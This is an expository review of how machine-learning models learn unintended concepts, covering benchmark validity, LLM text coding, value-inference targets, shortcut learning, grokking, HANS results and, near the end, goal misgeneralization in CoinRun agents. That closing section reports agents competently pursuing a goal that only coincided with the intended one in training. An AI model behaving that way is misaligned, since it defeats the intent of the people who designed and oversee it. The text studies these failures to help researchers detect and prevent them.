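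Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people want) often had contested targets, such as "harmlessness". The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its 29 reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read.

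People disagree about what counts as harmless, so using a contested definition is not in itself a mistake. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to state which definition they use and, where no consensus exists, to say what the concept excludes, for example that reasoning does not include repeating a memorised answer. They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite concept separately.

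### Models that agree with people for the wrong reasons

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example to mark which comments express a moral concern. They usually check the model by measuring how often it agrees with trained human coders. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement shows reliability but not validity, because a model can reach the same label through a shortcut. In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, for instance, models used the number of words two sentences shared to judge whether one implied the other.

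People can also share the model's mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the raters agreed partly because both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

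In another of Pita's examples, four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes written by sociologists. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors depended on characteristics of the speaker, such as whether they were a refugee or a host. A researcher using its labels could have reported a difference between the groups that came only from the model's errors. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one code, so the difficulty of the task alone does not explain it.

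In Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, the researcher breaks the idea into components and turns each one into a yes-or-no question. The model must answer each question and quote the words in the text that support its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label.

Pita's main example is "care", one of the basic moral concerns in moral foundations theory. It has three questions:

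- **Detection:** does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- **Distinction:** is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, rather than just a negative feeling?
- **Appraisal:** does the writer take a stance towards the suffering?

The table applies these questions to four invented texts and compares the results with those of a shortcut that checks for the words "suffer", "pain" or "harm". Here, a text qualifies only if all three answers are yes.

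| Text | Shortcut | Detection | Distinction | Appraisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They left the dog in a hot car for hours. How could anyone do that?" | Not care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Care |
| "The patient suffered two broken ribs and reported severe pain." | Care | Yes | Yes | No | Not care |
| "I suffered through three hours of that film, and nobody should have to." | Care | Yes | No | Yes | Not care |
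| "They turned a sick man away because of his surname, which is a disgrace." | Not care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Care |

The first three texts are separating cases, because the shortcut gets each of them wrong. For the first text, the model could quote "left the dog in a hot car" as evidence for detection and "How could anyone do that?" for appraisal. The fourth text shows a gap in the questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Pita says that a text about care must also differ from one about fairness, loyalty or authority, but none of the three questions clearly checks this. Many readers would say the fourth text is mainly about fairness.

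Pita's own rule is more flexible than "all three" because it gives each answer a weight. The researcher estimates the weights from human labels and then compares them with the theory. If the weight on appraisal is close to zero, the rule makes almost no use of something that is essential in the theory, and the researcher should revise the questions. The comparison matters because the human coders may have used a shortcut too.

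The method makes the last step visible, but a language model still answers each question and could use a shortcut. A quotation shows that the text contains relevant evidence, but the model may not have relied on it. The method also does not show how a model reaches its label when it answers in one step. Pita acknowledges that a mistaken theory would produce a valid measure of the wrong idea. Grain calibration is so far a well-argued proposal, since the paper reports no new data and leaves a full demonstration to later work.

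### Writing the intention down

The cases above suggest a procedure for developers to follow before they test a model:

1. **Collect examples and near-misses from different stakeholders.** A near-miss is a case that looks like an example but falls outside the concept. In a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that developers should build predictive algorithms together with the people they are likely to affect. For the hospital programme, that includes patients who rarely see a doctor.
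2. **Ask for reasons.** Reasons reveal the components of the concept, and two people who give the same answer for different reasons will probably disagree about some other case.
3. **Record disagreements.** A majority vote hides them. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of subjective ratings and checking whether groups of raters differ.
4. **Fix the record before anyone sees the results.** Otherwise it is tempting to reinterpret failures. A developer whose classifier flags inked moles could decide afterwards that "suspicious to a doctor" was the intended concept all along.
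5. **List the separating cases that the record implies, with the expected answers.**

For the hospital programme, the list could begin like this:

| Patient | Should the programme select this patient? | What the case separates |
|---|---|---|
| Has five chronic conditions but rarely sees a doctor, so costs little | Yes | Need from cost |
| Had one expensive operation and has fully recovered | No | Need from cost |
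| Is very ill, but extra appointments would not help | Nurses say yes, managers say no | Need from benefit |

Disagreements like the one over the last patient belong in the record. Asking more people might not settle them, because nurses and managers may want the programme to do different things. Developers can then choose one purpose openly, build separate models, or have staff decide such cases.

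When stakeholders disagree, no single set of answers can satisfy all of them. Suppose two groups disagree on 8% of cases. In each of those cases, at least one group will count the model's answer as an error. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 8%, so at least one group sees an error rate of 4% or more. A model that scores 99% against majority labels may still do much worse by one group's standards.

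Developers will also need to update the record. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as a repeated, two-way process that requires regular monitoring, partly because values change. Updating the record does not conflict with the fourth step as long as developers date each change, give a reason for it and test the new version on new cases.

### Intentions, interests and values

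Even a detailed record does not settle which of a person's wishes a system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. Suppose Sam tells an AI assistant to put all of Sam's savings into a company a friend recommended.

- Following **instructions** means buying the shares.
- Following **expressed intentions** means looking at what Sam is trying to achieve, such as a comfortable retirement.
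- Following **revealed preferences** means going by Sam's past behaviour, which may include a gambling habit.
- Following **informed preferences** means doing what Sam would want if Sam were rational and knew that the company was nearly bankrupt.
- Following Sam's **interests** means doing what is good for Sam, even if a fully informed Sam would enjoy the risk.
- Following **values** means doing what is morally right by Sam's or society's standards, which matters if Sam needs the money to support a child.

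Gabriel finds a problem with each possible target. Instructions can be followed too literally, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. The same behaviour can fit many different goals, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. Informed preferences can still be cruel. Interests give no way to weigh one person against another, and people disagree about values. Gabriel still thinks values are the best target, but sees the main task as finding a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept.

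The argument shows that "what people meant" can refer to several things, and that more data on human behaviour will not settle which one to use. Whether to go by behaviour or by interests is a moral question. This difficulty occurs even in narrow tools, as with the pathologist's and the patient's different ideas of melanoma. One reply is that Gabriel is mainly concerned with powerful, general systems, and that narrow tools need much less agreement. For example, doctors who use a pneumonia model only have to agree on whether "risk" means risk with or without hospital care.

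### Inferring values under the wrong concepts

A system that infers what people want from their behaviour, instead of asking them, can get it wrong. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise she can do this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

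The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goals R that best explain a person's actions ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

It assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues also infer the person's simplified picture, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

They compared the two methods on simulated walkers in three small mazes. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred a pink goal but did not notice the gaps in the walls. It went to the pink goal in the one maze where it could get there without using a gap, and to a yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The first maze distinguished the two preferences, because a walker who preferred yellow would not have gone to pink there.

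The researchers gave the same task to 100 people. In this scenario 70% inferred the right preference, and in the three easier ones at least 98% did. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that walkers might overlook the gaps, and had built the joint method to allow for this one possibility. In real life an observer would first have to think of that possibility, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

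The experiment shows that an observer who assumes the wrong picture of the world can draw wrong conclusions about values from correct data about behaviour. Alice arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept, since she knows what an unlocked building is. The failure is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because telling someone a fact is easier than teaching them a concept.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a young child who watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. The child will often say that there is now more juice, so a child and an adult can both ask for "the same amount" and have different concepts in mind. The paper also cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached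 rabbit part", and everything the speaker does would fit both meanings. The juice example is more useful for judging a model, because pouring the juice into another glass shows that the child's concept differs from the adult's.

### Cases that nobody has thought about

Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that a system cannot fully learn people's concepts without learning something about their values. The argument challenges ELK ("eliciting latent knowledge"), a research proposal to train a system to answer factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", so that people can judge its plans by their own values. Miles replies that sufficiently strange situations will not fit people's existing concepts. People then revise or extend the concepts, and how they do so depends on what they care about. Data consisting only of factual questions leave this out, so a system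 could learn every current concept correctly and still fail to predict how people would extend it.

Suppose a new scanner finds tiny clusters of abnormal skin cells that no existing definition covers. People who mainly fear missing a dangerous tumour may decide to call them cancer, while those who mainly want to avoid needless surgery may not. The two groups could have agreed on every earlier case, so labels for those cases would not show how either group would classify the new clusters.

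Miles's post is a short sketch and does not prove the claim. Facts will settle some new cases. If years of follow-up showed that the clusters never spread, both groups would probably stop calling them cancer. Values still affect which facts people consider relevant, but a system may not need to know much about those values to make a good guess. It could also refer unfamiliar cases to people instead of deciding for itself how the concept applies, if it can recognise those cases and people can understand what it shows them. Miles's argument is therefore strongest for systems that must act on their own in situations very unlike their training data. For anyone testing a more ordinary model, it is a reason to mark some cases as undecided and count neither answer as an error until stakeholders decide.

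## What training leads a model to learn

When several concepts fit the training examples, the one a model learns depends on how easy each concept is to learn, the design of the network, the training objective, the cases in the data and their order. Writing down the intended concept does not make the model learn it.

### Shortcut learning as a theory

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that many failures of neural networks have a common cause, which is that the data allow an easier rule than the intended one and the network learns the easier rule. One network had learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relying on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach.

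The paper names four things that determine which rules are easy to learn: the architecture (the network's design), the training data, the loss function (the penalty that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. The network that sorted stars and moons by location shows the effect of architecture. It was fully connected, so it could treat each position in the picture differently. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

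They conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This claim is hard to test because any rule a network has learned can count as the easiest unless somebody measures ease beforehand. The field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026).

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made the idea testable by separating a cue's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, the intended cue was right 90% of the time. A second cue was less predictive, but they made it more available by giving it larger values in the input. When the second cue was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large, networks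 relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. Ease can therefore outweigh accuracy, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued, but whether it does depends on the network and on how much the cues differ in predictivity and availability.

A famous example of shortcut learning also needs qualifying. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and others made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, and networks mostly classified them by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the texture also filled the background of these pictures. It also points out that a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't depend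 on that cue in ordinary photographs.

They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Comparing the texture and shape results is not quite fair, because by the paper's own measures smoothing left about half the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing networks on the same shuffled pictures avoids this problem, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on them. Reliance on each cue also varied by field. Medical models depended most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. So the architecture alone does not show which shortcut a network has learned.

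### The trade-off between fit and complexity

A model can learn a simple rule even when a more complex one fits the data slightly better. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains this with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns every setting a probability based on the data instead of picking a single one.

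An informal version of the derivation has four steps:

1. Let ℓ be a setting's loss, meaning the average of −log(the probability it gives to the correct label). The probability it gives to all n labels together is then exp(−nℓ).
2. The Bayesian weight of a solution is the sum of these probabilities over all the settings near it. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to the sum.
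3. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. For ε = 1/n, the volume is about n^(−λ).
4. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nℓ) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the cost:

cost ≈ nℓ + λ log n

The solution with the lower free energy has the higher probability. A low λ means that many nearby settings work about as well. Halving the permitted error divides the volume of settings that meet it by about a thousand if λ is 10, and by about 10^15 if λ is 50.

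Suppose a simple rival concept has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, while the intended concept has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 50.

| Training examples | Cost of the simple rival | Cost of the intended concept | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 | Simple rival |
| 42,600 | 4,793 | 4,793 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | Intended concept |

The simple rival wins as long as n / log n is less than the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 40 / 0.01 = 4,000, so the simple rival wins up to about 42,600 examples. If including more separating cases doubled the difference in loss to 0.02 and left the complexities unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 19,800 examples.

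If both solutions have the same loss, the nℓ terms cancel. The rival is then ahead by 40 log n, which is 368 at 10,000 examples and 461 at 100,000, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the rival.

These figures illustrate the trade-off and do not predict what a real network will do. The formula leaves out smaller terms and holds only for large n. Ordinary training also follows a single path through the parameter settings rather than weighing all of them, so it only approximates the Bayesian result. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence that the approximation is useful. In experiments by Carroll and colleagues, small transformers first approached a simple general solution and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the data. The formula predicts this order if longer training has a similar effect to more data. The simple solution was the more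 general one here, so a preference for simplicity does not always favour the wrong concept.

### Testing the trade-off

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a closely related formula. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number of examples times the extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. The networks' task was to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but usually less reliable cue than its shape. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

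In a second version, each picture had a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network could use the watermark only by memorising many patterns. With more data, the networks relied less on the shape and more on the watermark. A larger dataset can therefore move a model towards the intended concept or away from it, depending on whether that concept is the best predictor in the data.

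The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. But to make the predictions, the researchers had to know every cue in advance and measure its complexity by training networks on that cue alone. The networks also shifted gradually from one cue to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the case of equal losses using the bracket task of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit all the training data. They estimated how much adding copies of each training string would change the complexity of each solution. They then made new training sets with more of the kinds of string that affected the two solutions differently. One kind was "almost nested", such as a correct "(())" followed by an extra "))". Both rules reject such strings, so these strings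 do not separate the two rules.

The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. With the original data, the networks averaged 31% accuracy on separating strings, scored by the nesting rule. Adding extra "almost nested" strings lowered the average to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned the counting rule. Adding extra "almost equal" strings, whose bracket counts nearly match, instead raised the average from 31% to about 50%. So cases on which two concepts agree can still affect which concept a network learns.

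The second result came about unexpectedly. Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" strings to make the counting rule more complex, but both rules became less complex, nesting more so than counting. Developers who have cases that separate the intended rule from its rival would probably do better to add those to the training data, since they directly raise the rival's loss.

### Changing the network or the objective

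*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with plain fully connected networks on parity problems. The label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input is odd or even, and longer inputs make the rule harder to find. The transformers coped better with wrong labels, which the plain networks overfitted more easily. But the transformers struggled to learn complex rules, even reliable ones, while the plain networks improved steadily on them with more data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) similarly argues that a preference for simple functions can stop transformers from learning the right rule when the inputs are noisy.

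Paren also found that more data can hurt if training time is limited. A transformer twice as wide, with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps, did worse than the smaller version. Its accuracy on the training data also stayed low, so it had not finished learning. The Bayesian formula does not cover this case because it leaves out the time needed to find a solution.

The training objective can also affect which cues a model learns. A standard classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture, so once an easy cue predicts the label, learning anything else does little to improve its training performance. A generative classifier instead learns what the pictures in each class look like, so it has to model the bird as well as the water behind it. It then chooses the class under which a new picture is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*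 (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two on five benchmarks. In the table, "hard cases" are either the group with the lowest accuracy, usually one in which a familiar cue is misleading, or data from a new source.

| Benchmark | Standard: ordinary cases | Standard: hard cases | Generative: ordinary cases | Generative: hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
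| Hair colour in portraits | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases every time, but scored almost 11 points lower on ordinary comments. For hair colour, a standard classifier with rebalanced training data came within half a point of the generative one on hard cases. The two kinds of classifier also used different architectures, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference. Shortcuts also occur in models trained without labels.

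### A solution that changed while the training score did not

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tracked how one network's internal solution developed during training. The task was addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Its training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

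The finished network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotation. It used five frequencies, meaning five speeds at which the angle changes as the number increases. Removing these from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies improved performance slightly. The researchers could then apply two measures to earlier versions of the network. "Excluded loss" is the training loss without the five frequencies, and "restricted loss" is the loss with only those frequencies.

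| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Near zero | Falls suddenly | The network sheds what it had memorised |

For 8,000 epochs the network gave the same correct answers on its training data while it shifted from memorisation to rotation. The likely cause is weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, because rotation needs smaller parameters than memorisation. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never made the change. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a choice between solutions with comparable training losses, determined by the difference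 in their complexity multiplied by log n.

An inspection at epoch 1,000 would have correctly found memorisation, but that finding would not have described the finished network. At epoch 5,000 the network contained parts of both solutions. Evidence from inside a model therefore applies to the version researchers inspected, and further training can make it out of date.

Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with shortcut learning. First, memorisation fails on held-out pairs, so the test score eventually distinguished the two solutions. If a network switched between two rival concepts that both fit the test data, neither the training score nor the test score would show it. Second, a new mechanism does not always mean a new concept. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which different training settings led to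 different mechanisms for this task. Two networks that add every pair correctly have learned the same concept, even if they compute the answer differently.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The easiest way to use them is to run the same separating cases through each one. This shows when the model's answers changed, and whether the final concept was stable or had only just appeared. The method requires storage and one extra test per checkpoint, and it can reveal only differences between concepts that the developers have already thought of.

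Looking inside each checkpoint can reveal changes that do not yet affect the answers. To do this, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out the finished network's method, largely by hand. Their measures apply to one task, and they had no general way to predict when the test score would jump.

The local learning coefficient might provide a more general measure, since researchers can estimate it without knowing the mechanism. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) discusses using it to detect when and where a mechanism forms in a large language model. But such models have no independently identified mechanism against which to check the signal, and the coefficient may add nothing to simpler measures of how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters. Even if the signal were reliable, it would show only that something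 had formed, and researchers would still have to find out what it was.

### Tracking when a feature forms

Researchers can also follow a single internal feature, a pattern of activity that responds to a particular kind of input, during training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that what a feature responds to seems to settle before its effect on the output does. Selection among features appears largely complete after the first 1% of training. If that holds widely, developers could find out early whether a model has a feature for ink, when they would lose little training by changing the data and starting again.

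But an early check could miss features that form later. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) argues that the order of the examples influences which of several low-loss solutions training reaches, most strongly while a feature is forming. In its experiment this happened early, and the structure of the final solution was visible by epoch 30. But the paper predicts that each feature has its own sensitive period. If so, developers would have to keep checking throughout training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes experiments in which the order of the data changed how networks converged and how well they generalised. Two models trained on the same images in different orders may therefore need separate checks.

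Finding a feature in a model does not show that the model uses it for a given decision. A skin classifier, for example, could detect ink but give it no weight.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution looks for the examples responsible for a model's behaviour, and the survey by Barez and colleagues covers several approaches. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match a language model's output word for word. This can reveal copying, but a match does not prove that the passage caused the output. Gradient-based methods estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more. For large models, they need approximations to save computation and memory. Other methods estimate influence more directly by retraining on different subsets of the data, but this requires training many models.

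A list of influential examples may still not identify the concept a model learned. In the invented hospital, 185 of the 200 malignant lesions had ink beside them. If the training data were similar, most of the influential pictures of cancer would show ink whether the classifier had learned to detect ink or disease. The list would be more useful for suggesting a rival concept to test, for instance if the most influential examples for a wrongly flagged mole were mainly inked pictures of quite different lesions.

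Changing the suspected data and retraining the model gives stronger evidence than ranking influential examples, which can only suggest that the data mattered. Wang and Murfet did this with a three-million-parameter language model to study its induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The circuit hardly formed when they excluded the relevant words from the training objective, and it formed earlier and more strongly when they gave those words more weight.

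Even this small study took 16 training runs, and the estimates used to choose the data required a lot of computation. For a large model, developers could retrain a smaller version instead, but the smaller version might learn a different concept from the same data.

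## Testing on cases where the possible concepts disagree

A developer who suspects that a model has learned a rival concept can test for it without retraining the model or looking inside it:

1. Name a rival concept that also fits the training data.
2. Build inputs on which the rival and the intended concept give different answers.
3. Write down both answers for each input in advance.
4. Run the model and count how often it gives each answer.

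In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 sums like f(13, 17) = 15. The intended rule was to add two to the first number, but subtracting two from the second always gave the same answer. The two rules disagree on f(17, 5), where the intended rule gives 19 and the rival gives 3.

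On inputs like this, 65.3% of the model's answers followed the intended rule and 34.7% followed the rival. Someone who had written down only the intended answers would have seen 65.3% accuracy and might have blamed the errors on bad arithmetic. The test still could not rule out one rival. The first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so "use the first number" and "use the Chinese number" gave the same answer.

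### Three test designs

The easiest design is to find separating cases in existing data, like the 20 in the invented hospital's test set, and report the model's score on them. This design uses real cases and works best when the data record the suspected cue and contain enough cases where it misleads. But subgroups can differ in other ways. For example, melanomas that no doctor marked may be harder to recognise, so a low score on them does not prove that the model relies on ink.

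Another design is to test on data from a different source, such as a new hospital or camera, where accidental correlations probably differ. The tester does not need to know which cue the model uses, so this design is best for a first check or before a model moves to a new setting. However, a lower score does not identify the rival concept, and it may only mean that the new cases are harder.

Matched pairs are best when the tester has a particular rival concept in mind and can change its cue without changing the right answer. Winkler and colleagues did this by photographing the same moles with and without ink. Gao and colleagues also used matched pairs, with written medical cases for which Llama had to choose one of five diagnoses. Half of the training cases suggested a diagnosis early on, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. On new cases, Llama's accuracy fell from 65.8% without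 a suggestion to 37.0% with a wrong one. The medical evidence was the same in both versions, so the suggestion must have caused the fall.

### Matching words instead of meaning

A well-known early test of this kind comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right just by checking whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut would give the wrong answer if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply the second.

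MNLI, the usual training data for this task, contained few examples that counted against the shortcut. Word overlap gave the right answer in 2,158 pairs and the wrong one in 261. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could get them right with a second shortcut based on the negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The first sentence of each pair contains every word of the second, but implies it in only half of the pairs. The set covers three versions of the rival concept, depending on whether the second sentence rearranges words from the first, repeats consecutive words from it ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced") or repeats a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept"). They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so a model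 could not succeed by rejecting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student".

They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on both sets:

| Model | MNLI test | HANS, implied | HANS, not implied: rearranged words | HANS, not implied: run of words | HANS, not implied: clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
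| SPINN (uses sentence structure) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so the models made systematic errors on the pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second. BERT's average over the whole set is about 55%, which would have looked like guessing if the researchers had not separated the two kinds of pair. BERT used word order to some extent, getting 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but it got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object.

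Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Online workers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 for failing simple control questions. The workers did about equally well on pairs where the first sentence implies the second (75%) and pairs where it does not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the same shortcut.

### How later language models do

BERT still learns the shortcut seen in the 2019 scores. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 1–10% accuracy on the misleading pairs after ordinary training. The correction method with the best overall HANS score raised this to 19–55%.

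OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, did far better without any training on the task. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) measured its accuracy at 82% on HANS as a whole and 91% on MNLI, while their own BERT models averaged 52% and 84%. But Gao and colleagues found the old pattern in two mid-sized models they fine-tuned on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both scored 92–93% on ordinary pairs, but on the misleading ones Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% and Qwen 2.5 7B 45%. These studies used different models and methods, so they do not show whether GPT-4o did better because of its size or because it had no narrow training on MNLI. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models' training data may include it.

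A model that passes an old test may still use a shortcut on harder material. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) uses sentences of increasing complexity that describe either plausible or implausible events. Someone who relies on what usually happens instead of the sentence structure will do well only on the plausible ones. On easy questions about the simplest sentences, Anthropic's Claude answered 99.2% correctly for plausible events and 95.4% for implausible ones. For the most complex sentences, these figures were 80.9% and 43.0%. When Claude reasoned step by step before answering, they rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, nearly closing the gap. Even with reasoning, Claude got about 40% of the hard questions wrong. Unlike Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on the plausible sentences when they reasoned.

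### An agent that ran past the coin

Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn a goal other than the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

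The researchers call this **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It differs from specification gaming, because the reward was correct, and from a failure of capability, in which the agent would get stuck or die. The paper defines the second difference mathematically, by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if the agent is following a fixed policy without one. The calculation worked in a tiny grid world but quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

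Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. With random placement in just 2% of levels, agents missed the coin much less often at test time, and more random placement helped further. In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner during training. Enlarging the area where the cheese could appear helped less, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

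*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the rival goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. If 2% of levels separate the goals, for example, it loses at most 0.02. Training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible return can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that training can produce this agent, so it is consistent with the large improvement in CoinRun.

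Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. A second program, the adversary, tries to select training levels where regret is high. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, these will be levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In their experiments, this training was more robust than standard training, though some agents still misgeneralized. The method also requires a correct reward on the separating levels, so someone must already have decided what the agent should do there.

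A case where concepts disagree can also help distinguish between two unintended concepts. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to reach the wall that the coin always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the idea that it had learned to run right.

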